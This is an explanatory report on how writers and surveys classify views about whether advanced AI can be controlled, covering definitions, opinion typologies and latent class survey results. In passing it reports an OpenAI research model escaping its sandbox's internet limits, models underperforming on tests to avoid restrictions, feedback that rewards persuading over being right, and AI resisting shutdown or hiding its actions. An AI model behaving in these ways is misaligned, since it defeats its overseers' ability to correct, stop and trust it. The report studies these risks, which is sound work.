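# Public stances on whether advanced AI can be controlled, and how their claims can be tested

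## What it means to control an AI system

Controlling an artificial intelligence (AI) system means being able to direct, correct and stop it. Whether people will keep that ability as AI improves is among the most disputed questions about the technology. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it in the early decades of computing (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Pessimists think people will probably lose control of very powerful AI. Optimists and pragmatists think people can keep control, though pragmatists think this will require testing, law and staged release. Doubters think AI will not soon be capable enough for the question to arise. Evidence is relevant to much of this disagreement, but only once the parties define their terms.

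### Systems that nobody wrote line by line

An ordinary program follows instructions its programmers wrote, and a programmer who wants to know why it did something can find the code responsible. The AI systems now in dispute are trained instead. Developers set up a neural network, a very large web of simple connected units in which a number called a weight gives the strength of each connection. In the first stage of training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. Whenever it makes a mistake, such as predicting the wrong next word, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little so that it does better. This takes weeks or months. The developers then refine the result, partly by reinforcement learning, in which they reward outputs they like and penalise outputs they do not. The finished network is called a model.

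A model by itself only turns an input into an output. Developers make it into an agent by adding software that gives it tools, such as a memory and a web browser, and lets it work through many steps towards a goal with little supervision. For example, an agent can book a flight instead of just explaining how to book one, as a chatbot would. Agents are harder to control because a person has less chance to step in before a mistake causes harm.

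Developers can inspect every weight in a model and still not know what it will do. A model has billions or trillions of weights, and what it has learned is spread across so many of them that researchers often cannot trace how an input led to an output. Bengio and colleagues judge that existing techniques for explaining a model's inner workings rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead.

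Developers also cannot infer a model's behaviour from what they rewarded, because the reward captures only part of what they wanted. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right without making the answers right more often. An AI system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The training scores could not have revealed this, because getting the coin and going to that spot had earned the same reward. Developers therefore learn how a model behaves largely by testing it.

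### Control, loss of control and alignment

In this report, control of an AI system means the ability of the people responsible for it to direct, correct and stop it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even writers who discuss losing control at length seldom define control. They define it more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By their definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, as when fake evidence made with AI overwhelms a court. This broader definition suits the study of institutions, but it doesn't separate pessimists from optimists about controlling advanced AI. Both would have to accept that people have been losing some control in this sense for a long time, as Chin and colleagues themselves say.

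They observe that control comes in degrees and always belongs to somebody, and both points still apply. When a chatbot refuses a customer's request because its developer trained it to, it is under the developer's control and, to that extent, outside the customer's.

Directing a system is also less simple than giving it orders. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) adopts four types of control from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Suppose an office manager tells an agent to free up space on a server. Under explicit control, the agent follows the order literally and may delete the backups. Under implicit control, it applies common sense and deletes temporary files. Under intention-based control, it works out what the manager wants to achieve, perhaps a website that stays up over the weekend, and serves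 that goal. Under delegated control, it acts without waiting for an order, based on its own estimate of what the manager would approve. Moving from explicit towards delegated control makes a disaster from overly literal obedience less likely, but makes the agent's conduct harder to predict. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can fully control a system with any autonomy. He may be right, but full control in that sense is a high bar, since people can often stop and correct a system even when they could not have predicted everything it would do.

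Loss of control, in a definition close to the wording of Bengio and colleagues, is a state in which no one can direct, correct or stop an AI system, or can do so only through extreme effort or sacrifice. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, uses a broader definition. As quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), it covers humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", even if they could easily regain it. An agent that ignored its instructions for an afternoon might meet the European definition but would fall far short of the first. Uuk and colleagues cite a scale that runs from deviation (little harm, soon ended) through bounded loss of control (severe harm that people can still end) to strict loss of control (severe harm that persists), which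 is the only grade that meets the definition used here.

Loss of control can be active or passive. In active loss of control, the system works around oversight, for instance by hiding what it does or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people hand over one decision after another, out of trust or because their competitors have done so, until they can no longer follow the decisions or take them back.

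An AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its developers or users intend, and misaligned if it doesn't. Alignment is easy to confuse with control because a system that robustly pursued its developers' aims would let them correct it, and so keep it under their control. But a misaligned system may still be under control if monitoring and tight permissions contain it, though Uuk and colleagues warn that it is disputed whether any such measures could suffice for highly capable systems. The extreme case of a highly capable system is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of mental work.

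### Three meanings of "controllable"

In the most modest sense, people who call AI controllable mean that someone can stop a particular system today. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a working example, a service called Control Room that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, introduced in November 2026. Control Room gives every research job an identity number. Each time a job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks the number with Control Room. Within 35 seconds of an order to stop the job, the check starts to fail and the model produces nothing more for it. The mechanism does not rely on the job's own code to carry out the order, and if Control Room breaks down, no job gets any output.

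The 35 seconds are counted from the order to stop, however, and a person or an automated system has to give that order. Two months earlier, an OpenAI research model had found a way around the internet restrictions of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to isolate it from the outside world. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run then failed to stop automatically, which left staff confused about whether it should stop, and they shut it down manually about two and a half hours later.

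A stronger meaning of control is that developers will still be able to correct and stop AI systems as they become more capable and independent. An off switch that works on this year's model is only weak evidence that next year's will be controllable in this sense. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist said that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling its models at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

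The strongest meaning is that people could keep a superintelligence correctable indefinitely. Here the safeguards would have to hold against something better at planning than the people who designed them, and go on holding. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, report wide agreement, among experts who think superintelligence feasible soon, that people could not keep control of one built before the alignment problem is solved. What divides those experts is whether a solution will arrive in time. (Two of the four authors work for ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, so their word on how wide the agreement is deserves some caution.)

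People who disagree about whether AI can be controlled may mean different things by "control". An engineer on a panel might say that AI is controllable, meaning that her team can halt any job within a minute. A critic might say that it is not, meaning that nobody knows how to keep a machine much cleverer than its makers correctable for good. Both may be right, and they might agree on every fact and forecast, even though the audience hears a contradiction.

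Survey questions can also leave unclear which AI systems they refer to. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts whether "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and 35% agreed. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5, academic researchers averaged 2.93 and safety researchers 1.29, though there were only about ten safety researchers. The statement has no time frame, so people could reasonably give opposite answers depending on whether they were thinking of a present-day chatbot or a superintelligence. Field's figures don't show how much of the gap is real disagreement. Some of it surely is, since those who agreed with the statement also tended to believe that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own.

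### Five questions about control

When two people mean the same thing by "control", any remaining disagreement falls under five questions. This division is the report's own.

1. Capability: will AI be able to do what escaping human control would take?
2. Pace: will safeguards keep up?
3. Goals: will systems pursue ends that no one intended, including resisting correction?
4. Detection: will people notice in time?
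5. Recovery: can people stop failures and repair them?

Bengio and colleagues have the published scheme closest to this one. They name three conditions for loss of control: the system has the necessary capabilities, it has a tendency to use them harmfully, and people deploy it where it has the access and opportunity to do so. Detection and recovery have separate questions here because a person can grant all three conditions and still expect an alert monitor or a good off-switch to keep the system under control.

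Researchers usually list carrying out long plans, deceiving people, evading monitoring and copying itself to other computers among the abilities that could help an AI system escape human control. Experts disagree about which combination would be enough, and at what level. A system would also need to combine several of these abilities in the right order and outside the laboratory, so one impressive ability is weak evidence that it could escape.

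The question of pace compares the speed of AI progress with the speed of safety work, so somebody who expects slow AI progress may still answer no if they expect safety work to be even slower. Competition matters because a company that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. Slow evidence matters too, because rules made before it arrives may turn out to be useless or harmful, while waiting for it leaves people exposed to risk.

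The question about goals concerns what a system tends to do, which researchers call its propensity, rather than what it can do. A system can acquire unintended goals from a flawed reward or by learning the wrong lesson, as the agent did with the coin. A well-known argument called instrumental convergence holds that almost any goal would give a capable system a reason to avoid being switched off. Someone might also deliberately set a system loose, out of malice or out of sympathy for it, in which case the question about goals no longer applies but the other four do.

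Evaluation awareness, a system's recognition that it may be in a test, makes it harder to catch problems in advance because systems sometimes behave differently when they are being tested. In some experiments, models scored worse than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions.

Recovery is easy when the system is running on the developer's own computers. Once a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, nobody can recall them. A system that helps to run a power grid may have a working off-switch that would be too disruptive to use.

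How the five answers combine depends on the kind of loss of control. To expect active loss of control from misaligned AI, a person has to think that systems will be capable enough and will pursue unintended goals, and that people will either miss the danger or fail to undo it. The pace of AI development determines how ready safeguards will be by then. Well-founded confidence that systems will lack either the capability or the unintended goals would defeat this argument, but confidence in detection alone would not, because people might notice a failure they cannot stop. Passive loss of control does not require unintended goals, since people could lose the ability to manage without AI systems even if every system did as it was told.

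### Kinds of claim and kinds of evidence

The claim that OpenAI's staff took about two and a half hours to end the September run is factual, and records can confirm or refute it now. "Before 2030 an AI system will copy itself to outside computers and survive there for a month" is a forecast, which anyone can check in 2030 if the forecaster has said what counts as surviving. A causal claim, such as that rewarding models for passing tests teaches them to cheat on tests, needs an experiment that changes only the reward. The view that a one per cent chance of catastrophe is too great a risk to take for faster medical research is a value judgement, which measurements can inform but not refute. Public statements often combine these kinds of claim. For example, "They are building something they will not be able to control, and they must stop" contains a forecast and a value judgement, and a listener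 may accept either without the other.

The evidence comes mostly from evaluations and incidents. An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do (its capability) or tends to do (its behaviour). An incident is an unplanned event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its permitted limits in the real world. The OpenAI run began as planned research and became an incident when the model reached an outside chatbot.

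Evaluators can repeat a test, vary one condition at a time and compare models. What they learn depends on whether the test measures the property it is supposed to measure (deception, for example, rather than the repetition of a memorised story), whether it covers the whole of that property, and whether the result would hold outside the test. Uuk and colleagues check all three in every study they review. The third is usually the weak point, and none of the 19 studies in their review, which covers systems available up to mid-2025, earned a high mark for it. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use, and that developers therefore need limited, monitored release and the ability to pause a model or roll it back. The gap between tests and actual use may be permanent for the most dangerous abilities, because no responsible researcher would let a model try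 to escape onto the open internet to see whether it could.

Incidents are more realistic than tests, but they are not designed to answer a question. We learn only of those that somebody noticed and chose to report, and a count of them is little use for estimating risk without some idea of how often systems ran without trouble. They are also poor evidence about the worst case. Uuk and colleagues point out that if an AI system escaped control for good, people might be unable to detect the event, trace it to its source or recover from it.

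## How writers have sorted attitudes to AI into types

A typology of opinion starts with a few questions on which people differ (the axes). The writer places people or texts according to their answers, then names the clusters. Vox's *Four different ways of understanding AI* (2023) uses two axes: whether AI will change the world a great deal, and whether the change will be good. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who thinks AI may be the best thing civilisation has made, is in the "big and good" corner. The researcher Katja Grace, who has warned of superhuman machines with goals that conflict with ours, is at the opposite end of the second axis. People who think AI is one more overrated product are in the half of the map where AI changes little.

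The choice of axes determines which disagreements a map can show. Suppose one person fears that AI will obey a dictator perfectly, and another fears that it will obey nobody. They disagree about whether AI can be controlled, but a map of how big AI's effects will be and whether they will be good or bad puts both people in the same corner. Researchers can also use statistics to find groups in survey answers, but the schemes described here all come from people reading, listening and arguing.

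### Sorting by mood and expected power

*VET* (Morris, 2026) offers a more elaborate scheme, meant to help the public assess what they read about AI in the American media. The name stands for its three axes. Valence is how negative or positive an attitude is. It covers the effects people expect, such as lost jobs or new medicines, their feelings about capitalism or technology companies, and any good or bad motives they ascribe to AI. Effectiveness is how capable and reliable they think AI is. Trajectory is how fast they expect the technology to improve, people to adopt it, and society to feel the results. These speeds can differ. For example, AI might find a promising drug in a week, but the trials on patients would still take years.

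Morris names four regions.

- **Hype** is positive and expects strong AI soon. Her examples include Andreessen's "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" and "The Gentle Singularity", an essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.
- **Doom** expects the same strength and speed, but is negative. Its best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- **Denial** is negative and thinks AI weak and slow to improve. Morris puts the linguist Emily Bender, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the psychologist Gary Marcus here.
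- **Normalcy** is neutral to positive, thinks AI moderately effective, and expects slow change. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare AI to electricity, are her main example.

Morris does not use control as an axis. She discusses it when explaining why Yudkowsky expects extinction, but her Doom region also includes the fear that criminals will use AI to design weapons or break into computers, where the AI does just what its user wants. Someone who expected a few rich companies to keep powerful AI firmly under their control, and hated the prospect, would also belong in Doom.

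Morris also argues that all four narratives exaggerate. Her evidence against Denial includes how quickly people took up chatbots and how AI systems scored on programming tests. She considers it contradictory to say both that AI doesn't work and that its rapid adoption will do harm, but both can be true, because a bad product can hurt many people if enough employers buy it. She objects that Doom leads the public to overestimate very improbable events. This assumes that the events are very improbable, which Yudkowsky disputes.

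In *The overlooked divide in the AI debate*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) sorts only AI's critics, according to whether they think AI is dangerous because it is too stupid or because it is becoming too smart. The "too stupid" critics worry about biased decisions on loans and job applications, or about invented facts, and many dismiss language models as "stochastic parrots". The "too smart" critics, including Häggström himself, ask what happens when AI can challenge humanity for control. He once hoped the two groups would join forces, because both favour strict regulation. He now doubts this is realistic, since the first group keeps playing down abilities that the second wants the public to take seriously.

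Schemes that group all of AI's critics together obscure the difference between those who think it is "too stupid" and those who fear losing control of it. If the "too stupid" critics are right about what AI can do, loss of control is unlikely. The two fears are still compatible, because an agent could be skilled enough to break into a server but misunderstand why it was sent there.

### Sorting by what people expect of control

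Only the scheme in the doctrines paper by Amadori and colleagues divides people by whether they believe AI can be controlled. The first question is whether AI will soon surpass humanity so far that it upsets the whole economic and political order. People who say no hold the replacement doctrine that AI will take over much human work, but states and economies will carry on, with people taking part at least as owners and consumers. For people who say yes, the second question is whether those who build such an AI can keep it under control. People who think so hold the dominance doctrine, and people who don't hold the extinction doctrine.

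According to the dominance doctrine, the first country or company to automate AI research will pull further and further ahead as its AI keeps improving itself, then use that lead to build weapons and defences that no rival can match. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is a clear proponent of this view. People who believe AI will cause extinction mostly agree about how fast it will advance, but expect the winner to lose control of its AI. Two people can therefore agree on most of the forecast and still disagree about whether to try to win the race or stop it.

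The tree leaves out some possibilities. Dominance combines the belief that superintelligence will be controllable with the belief that whoever builds it first will overpower everyone else, so a person who expected five companies to build controllable superintelligence in the same year would not fit any of the tree's doctrines. Replacement is also very broad, including both people who expect new jobs to make up for the old ones and people who expect almost nobody to have a job.

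A rougher division is popular among people who work on AI risk. *Three camps in AI x-risk discussions*, a post on the forum of effective altruism (a movement to do as much good as possible), sorts experts by how they regard "x-risk", the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. Doomers think such a disaster is almost certain. Worriers think it is possible, with estimates from below 0.1% to above 90%. Dismissers think the risk should play no part in policy. Yudkowsky and Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, are doomers.

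According to the post, doomers usually believe that intelligence has a "secret sauce", which humans have and chimpanzees lack. Methods for aligning today's AI would then fail on the first system to acquire it. A commenter objected that Leahy is frightened for the opposite reason, because he thinks no secret ingredient is missing and more data and computing power will be enough. The post's author conceded that someone could be a doomer either because they believe in the secret sauce or because they believe very powerful AI is almost here. Another commenter noted that belief in the secret sauce reassures some people, because they expect a truly intelligent machine to see reason and behave morally. Believing in the secret sauce is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for being a doomer.

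The post is more helpful on dismissers, because it lists their reasons. Some think dangerous AI is far off, that it will come gradually enough for society to adjust, or that control will be easy. These are answers to the questions about capability, pace and goals, and evidence could weaken any of them. Others think the proposed remedies are worse than the risk, which is partly a value judgement. A few would not much mind if AI replaced humanity, and no measurement could refute that preference.

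Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the campaigning organisation Future of Life Institute, divides the AI safety community into two camps in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025). Camp A wants to race to superintelligence safely, arguing that somebody will build it anyway, so their own company or country had better be first. Camp B does not want to race at all, and its usual reasons include fears that superintelligence would be "uncontrollable" or lead to tyranny, disempowerment or extinction. Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B tends to favour binding standards like those for new medicines.

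Tegmark's test of membership in Camp B is whether someone has signed a 2025 public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it. He offered it to the heads of all the leading American AI companies, and none signed. But signatures are an imperfect guide to belief. Tegmark reports that someone at a top company would have signed but feared for his career. A commenter who seems to work at OpenAI refused on the grounds that a ban on something so ill-defined would drive development into secrecy. Camp B is also divided about control, since some members want superintelligence never built and others want it built once someone can do so safely. Its defenders reply, correctly, that both groups would recommend the same thing now. That is a good reason for an alliance, but it doesn't show what either group thinks about control.

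### Sorting by habits, vocabulary and power

Some schemes sort people by something other than their views on whether AI can be controlled. Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026), for example, sorts them roughly by how much they use AI and whether they accept it, though it doesn't state these axes. It has three camps. Power users run AI agents around the clock. Doubters see glitchy chatbots and don't use what AI can now do. Resisters understand AI, think they know where it is heading and want no part of it. A power user may think AI will kill everyone, and a resister may object only to a nearby data centre.

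Axios' doubters are also a narrower group than people who are skeptical about loss of control. Axios assumes they doubt because they have not kept up. That may be true of many people who tried a free chatbot once, but not of Marcus, who argues that the technical approach behind today's models cannot succeed and that AI needs explicit knowledge and logical rules as well.

An earlier attempt shows how quickly the groups change. Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, sorted people partly by vocabulary. Doomsayers, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, talked about safety. Reformers talked about ethics or integrity and worried about racist policing and badly paid workers. Warriors talked about national security and competition with China. Schneier and Sanders placed Altman near the warriors because he was calling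 for rules against criminals and terrorists that would also burden his smaller competitors.

They wrote mainly about the control of companies and sided with the reformers. They gave opponents of AI regulation no faction of their own, mentioning only a few investors on the edge of the warriors. Three years later, Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) begins its guide with two groups of such opponents, the "effective accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and a "tech right" that also cites the race with China. It also describes a populist right, whose leading voice, Steve Bannon, appeared beside the socialist senator Bernie Sanders in September 2026 to demand restrictions on AI.

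Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared one manifesto from each of three groups: people focused on existential risk (Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute), supporters of acceleration (Andreessen), and scholars critical of AI's present harms (the Distributed AI Research Institute). One of their four axes, which comes close to control, is whether a text treats AI's future as inevitable or as something people can shape. They judged all three texts fatalistic because each presents a single future as certain unless people adopt its remedy. But this finding is about steering the technology as a whole, so Andreessen could think that resisting technological progress is hopeless and still be sure that every AI system will have a working off-switch.

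### The schemes compared

None of these writers set out to sort people into optimists, pessimists, pragmatists and doubters, so the matches in the table are approximate. A dash means the scheme has no group for that stance.

| Scheme | Optimist | Pessimist | Pragmatist | Doubter | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | Hype | Doom, except fears of misuse | – | Denial and most of Normalcy | Absent |
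| Amadori and colleagues | Dominance (about control, if not the outcome); hopeful part of replacement | Extinction | – | Most of replacement | An axis, between dominance and extinction |
| *Three camps in AI x-risk discussions* | Dismissers who expect control to be easy | Doomers and the gloomiest worriers | Many other worriers | Dismissers who think dangerous AI is far off | Implied |
| Tegmark | Part of Camp A | Part of Camp B | Some of each camp | – | Implied |
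| Axios | Some power users | Some resisters | – | Doubters, loosely | Absent |
| Häggström | – | "Too smart" critics | – | "Too stupid" critics | Implied |
| Schneier and Sanders | Some warriors | Doomsayers | Reformers, loosely | – | Implied for doomsayers only |
| Oldenburg and Papyshev | Accelerationists | Existential-risk proponents | – | Critical scholars, loosely | Implied, for the technology as a whole |

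Pessimists are the easiest to find, since every scheme includes some, though not always under their own heading. Pragmatists are the hardest, and no scheme has a type that closely matches them. Most of the axes sort people by what they expect AI to do or how they feel about it, but a pragmatist's forecast depends on which measures people take. A scheme based on forecasts would therefore class pragmatists as optimists or pessimists depending on whether they trust governments to take the right measures.

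### Where does Dario Amodei belong?

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He has written at length about AI's promise and its dangers, so his attitude should be easy to classify.

Dario Amodei appears in two opposite regions of Morris's scheme. She gives his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" as an example of Hype, and she names him among the signatories of a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which she discusses under Doom. She adds that some signatories may have meant only that the risk was above zero. Amadori and colleagues connect him with all three of their doctrines. They say the same essay embodies the replacement doctrine, but also cite it under dominance, for the idea that a coalition of democracies should stay ahead. They treat the 2023 statement as an expression of the extinction doctrine.

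Tegmark counts Amodei in Camp A. The post on three camps doesn't mention him, but a commenter guesses that many people at Anthropic are worriers who think it best to push ahead. Häggström's "too smart" critics expect, as Anthropic does, that AI may soon improve itself, but Häggström wants governments to halt the race Anthropic is in. Schneier and Sanders classify people by vocabulary, and Amodei talks like a doomsayer about safety and like a warrior about China. Axios would presumably call him a power user, a label that doesn't indicate his views on control.

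Journalists are no more reliable in classifying him. *Doomers and boosters* (2026), an article from the news agency AFP published by eNCA, presents him as the leading doomer inside the industry, while Texas Public Radio lists him with the effective altruists.

Amodei can appear in several categories without contradicting himself. Amadori and colleagues list his estimate of the chance of catastrophe, including from deliberate misuse, as 10 to 25%. Someone who believes that can consistently write an essay about the likelier, good outcome and sign a warning about catastrophe. Morris sorts texts, so she can correctly file the two separately, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that their author is a believer in Hype or in Doom.

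That estimate doesn't make him a pessimist, because he does not think people will probably lose control. Texas Public Radio reports that he has also joined other heads of AI companies in calling for slower development, which suggests he thinks the good outcome will take deliberate effort. He is therefore closest to a pragmatist, the stance that most of these schemes leave out.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has spent years dismissing warnings of extinction, but writers classify him in ways that imply different beliefs. Amadori and colleagues call him a clean fit for one doctrine, apparently replacement, and cite him for the view that today's methods will not lead to human-level AI, which would make him a doubter. The post on three camps calls him a dismisser because he seems to think control will be easy, and eNCA puts him with the accelerationists. Those two placements suggest an optimist.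 LeCun can believe both that today's methods will fall short and that control will be easy, but different evidence would count against each belief. Rapid progress with today's methods would weaken the first without affecting the second, so labelling him "not worried" hides which belief a new result bears on.

### Names, overlaps and interests

Opponents supply many of the labels. Texas Public Radio reports that rival factions use "AI doomers" derisively for effective altruists, while eNCA uses "doomers" as an ordinary heading. The post on three camps includes an advance apology in case its terms insult anybody. Morris's labels "Hype" and "Denial" show her verdict before she begins her argument.

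In late 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton sorted opinion into an "AI is real and dangerous" camp, in which he put himself, and an "AI is fake and it sucks" camp. People in the second camp objected loudly. Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, called nearly everything about the division wrong and proposed at least nine groups of sceptics. One of those he listed, the programmer Simon Willison (2024), wrote in *11th December 2024* that the description of him sounded right. An easy way to test a type is to ask whether the people placed in it recognise themselves, and those in Newton's second camp did not.

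Overlap between types is a problem for counting people, but not if the types are meant only as bundles of ideas. Morris's paper places Hinton under both Doom and Hype, the latter because he thinks AI could be conscious. The investor Reid Hoffman's four types, which feature in McKinsey's *From doom to zoom in AI*, include "doomers" and "gloomers". In McKinsey's one-line definitions, doomers believe that AI will not align with human values however people deploy it, and gloomers believe that it needs close monitoring and control above all. Most doomers would surely agree with the gloomers, and so fit both types.

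Writers can also apply their own categories inconsistently. Texas Public Radio distinguishes effective altruists, who generally fund safety work, from "safetyists", who do the work and campaign for regulation. It then lists Yudkowsky, a researcher and campaigner, among the effective altruists.

Many of the people who propose these classifications have a position within them. Hoffman invests in AI. Tegmark asked his readers to sign the statement he was using to sort them. Two of the doctrines paper's four authors work at ControlAI, which a commenter on Tegmark's post places firmly in Camp B, and the other two work for Conjecture, Leahy's company. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, at least tells readers at the outset that a major player in his account funds his employer.

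An interest of this kind doesn't make a scheme wrong. Aschenbrenner and Yudkowsky could both accept the distinction between dominance and extinction. The interest is more likely to affect which positions get a name. In the doctrines paper, everyone who expects superintelligence soon also expects either a race for world domination or the loss of human control. The paper has no category for someone who expects superintelligence soon but thinks inspectors and licensing laws could keep it safe, and a campaign for prohibition would most need to answer that opponent.

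## What surveys show about who holds which view

Typologies drawn from texts list the possible views but don't show how many people hold each one. To find out, researchers can count the answers to a single survey question or look for groups of people who answer a set of questions similarly. Both methods cover only the questions asked, and researchers have seldom asked whether people can control AI.

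### How latent class analysis finds groups

Latent class analysis is a statistical method that infers hidden groups of respondents, called classes, from their patterns of answers. The researcher assumes that there are a certain number of classes, that each respondent belongs to exactly one, and that the probability of giving each answer depends on the respondent's class. She does not decide in advance what each class believes.

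She also assumes local independence, which means that within a class, a person's answer to one question gives no clue to their answer to another. If people who fear for their jobs also tend to fear for democracy, the model attributes the whole of that association to the mixture of classes. The probability of a pattern of answers is then

P(y₁, y₂, …, y_J) = Σₖ πₖ × P(y₁ | k) × P(y₂ | k) × … × P(y_J | k)

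Here J is the number of questions, y₁ is the answer to the first, πₖ is the share of the population in class k, and P(y₁ | k) is the probability that a member of class k gives that answer. The sum runs over all the classes.

Suppose 60% of the population belongs to a calm class and 40% to a worried class, and a survey asks whether AI will escape human control and whether governments should pause its development. Calm people say yes to the first question with probability 0.1 and to the second with probability 0.2. For worried people, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.7. The share of the population that says yes to both is 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.236. The shares for the other answer patterns are calculated the same way.

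| Answers | Calm people | Worried people | Total | Chance that someone with these answers is in the worried class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 1.2% | 22.4% | 23.6% | 95% |
| Yes, no | 4.8% | 9.6% | 14.4% | 67% |
| No, yes | 10.8% | 5.6% | 16.4% | 34% |
| No, no | 43.2% | 2.4% | 45.6% | 5% |

In the whole population, 38% say yes to the first question and 40% to the second. If the answers were unrelated, only about 15% would say yes to both. The classes explain why nearly 24% do.

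A real study works backwards from the totals to the classes. A computer starts with a random guess at the class sizes and probabilities and uses it to estimate how likely each respondent is to belong to each class. It then recalculates the sizes and probabilities from those estimates, repeating both steps until the fit stops improving. Because a bad first guess can lead to a poor solution, researchers run the procedure from many starting points. They also need more than two yes/no questions, because the model in this example has five unknowns. The four totals in the table must add up to 100%, so they supply only three independent numbers.

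Researchers have to choose the number of classes, because the data alone don't determine it. Adding a class never worsens the best possible fit, so they use measures that penalise complexity, such as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). It equals −2 ln L + p ln n, where L is the probability of the data under the model, p is the number of quantities the model estimates, and n is the number of respondents. A lower BIC is better. Researchers also reject solutions with tiny or unintelligible classes. Finally, they name the classes according to their own interpretation, which the statistics can't confirm.

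### Four levels of worry in the United States

Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, applied the method to 5,255 American adults whom the Pew Research Center had surveyed in August 2024. The three civil engineers wanted to know whether people who worry about AI also worry about dangerous driving, and found that they do. Of the nine questions they used, six asked how concerned people were about biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, weaker human connection and lost jobs. The other three asked whether people were more excited or more concerned about AI, whether they trusted it with important decisions, and whether regulation had gone far enough.

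The largest class, the "Concerned Pragmatists" (42.8% of adults), mostly said they were "very concerned" about each of the six risks. Members of "Extreme Alarm" (29.1%) mostly said "extremely concerned", and "Moderate Skeptics" (17.5%) mostly said "somewhat concerned". The "AI Ambivalent" (10.6%) gave scattered answers, but they trusted AI the most and were the most excited about it.

Rafe and colleagues conclude that Americans form qualitatively distinct groups rather than ranging from less to more worried, but their results make this doubtful. Three of the classes, which hold 89% of the population, differ mainly in whether people chose "somewhat", "very" or "extremely" for every risk. This looks a lot like a single scale divided into parts. The assumption of local independence also failed for 26 of the 36 pairs of questions. One likely reason is that some people favour strong words whatever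 the question, and a model that can't represent this habit separately may treat it as a class.

The researchers' choice of four classes was also partly a judgement. BIC kept improving up to seven classes, the most they tried. They stopped at four because the gains were shrinking and a fifth class would have left one group with only 1.5% of the sample. Two further results support the choice. The same four classes reappeared when they dropped any one of the questions, and separate analyses of Republicans and Democrats produced similar profiles.

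The "Concerned Pragmatists" were named for being very concerned rather than extremely concerned, so they may not be pragmatists in this report's sense. About 65% of them thought regulation had not gone far enough, compared with 67% of the Extreme Alarm class. None of the nine questions mentioned control or extinction, so these classes can't be used to estimate how many Americans are pessimists or optimists about control.

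### The Swedish question about uncontrollable machines

A Swedish survey did ask about control. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, wrote to a random sample of 4,046 adults between June and October 2024 and received 1,026 completed questionnaires. Of the respondents, 33.9% said AI would lead to "superintelligent machines that become impossible for humans to control", and almost a third of them expected this to take more than 20 years.

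They ran a latent class analysis on this and four other yes/no forecasts, and settled on three classes.

| AI will lead to | Everyone | Optimists (46.7%) | Ambivalents (42.2%) | Sceptics (11.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very significant medical advances | 83% | 96% | 81% | 33% |
| A very large rise in living standards | 40% | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| A very large rise in unemployment | 41% | 21% | 70% | 8% |
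| A very large deterioration of democracy | 39% | 14% | 69% | 28% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 34% | 11% | 65% | about 11% |

(The last figure for the sceptics is worked out here from the class sizes and the other figures in its row, so it is rough.)

About four-fifths of the Swedes who expected uncontrollable machines were in the ambivalent class, and 81% of that class also expected great medical advances. Expecting loss of control therefore seems to go with expecting AI to have large effects, both good and bad. No class expected only harm. The sceptics, who expected little of AI in either direction, are the closest to a group of doubters in any of these surveys.

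The Swedish optimists are harder to interpret. The question combines two forecasts, that superintelligence will exist and that nobody will be able to control it, so people who think superintelligence will never exist answer no, as do people who expect it soon but think it can be controlled. The survey also asked whether AI would come to do all types of jobs as well as humans, which might have helped to distinguish these groups, but Fors Connolly and colleagues left that question out of the class analysis because it described neither a good nor a bad outcome.

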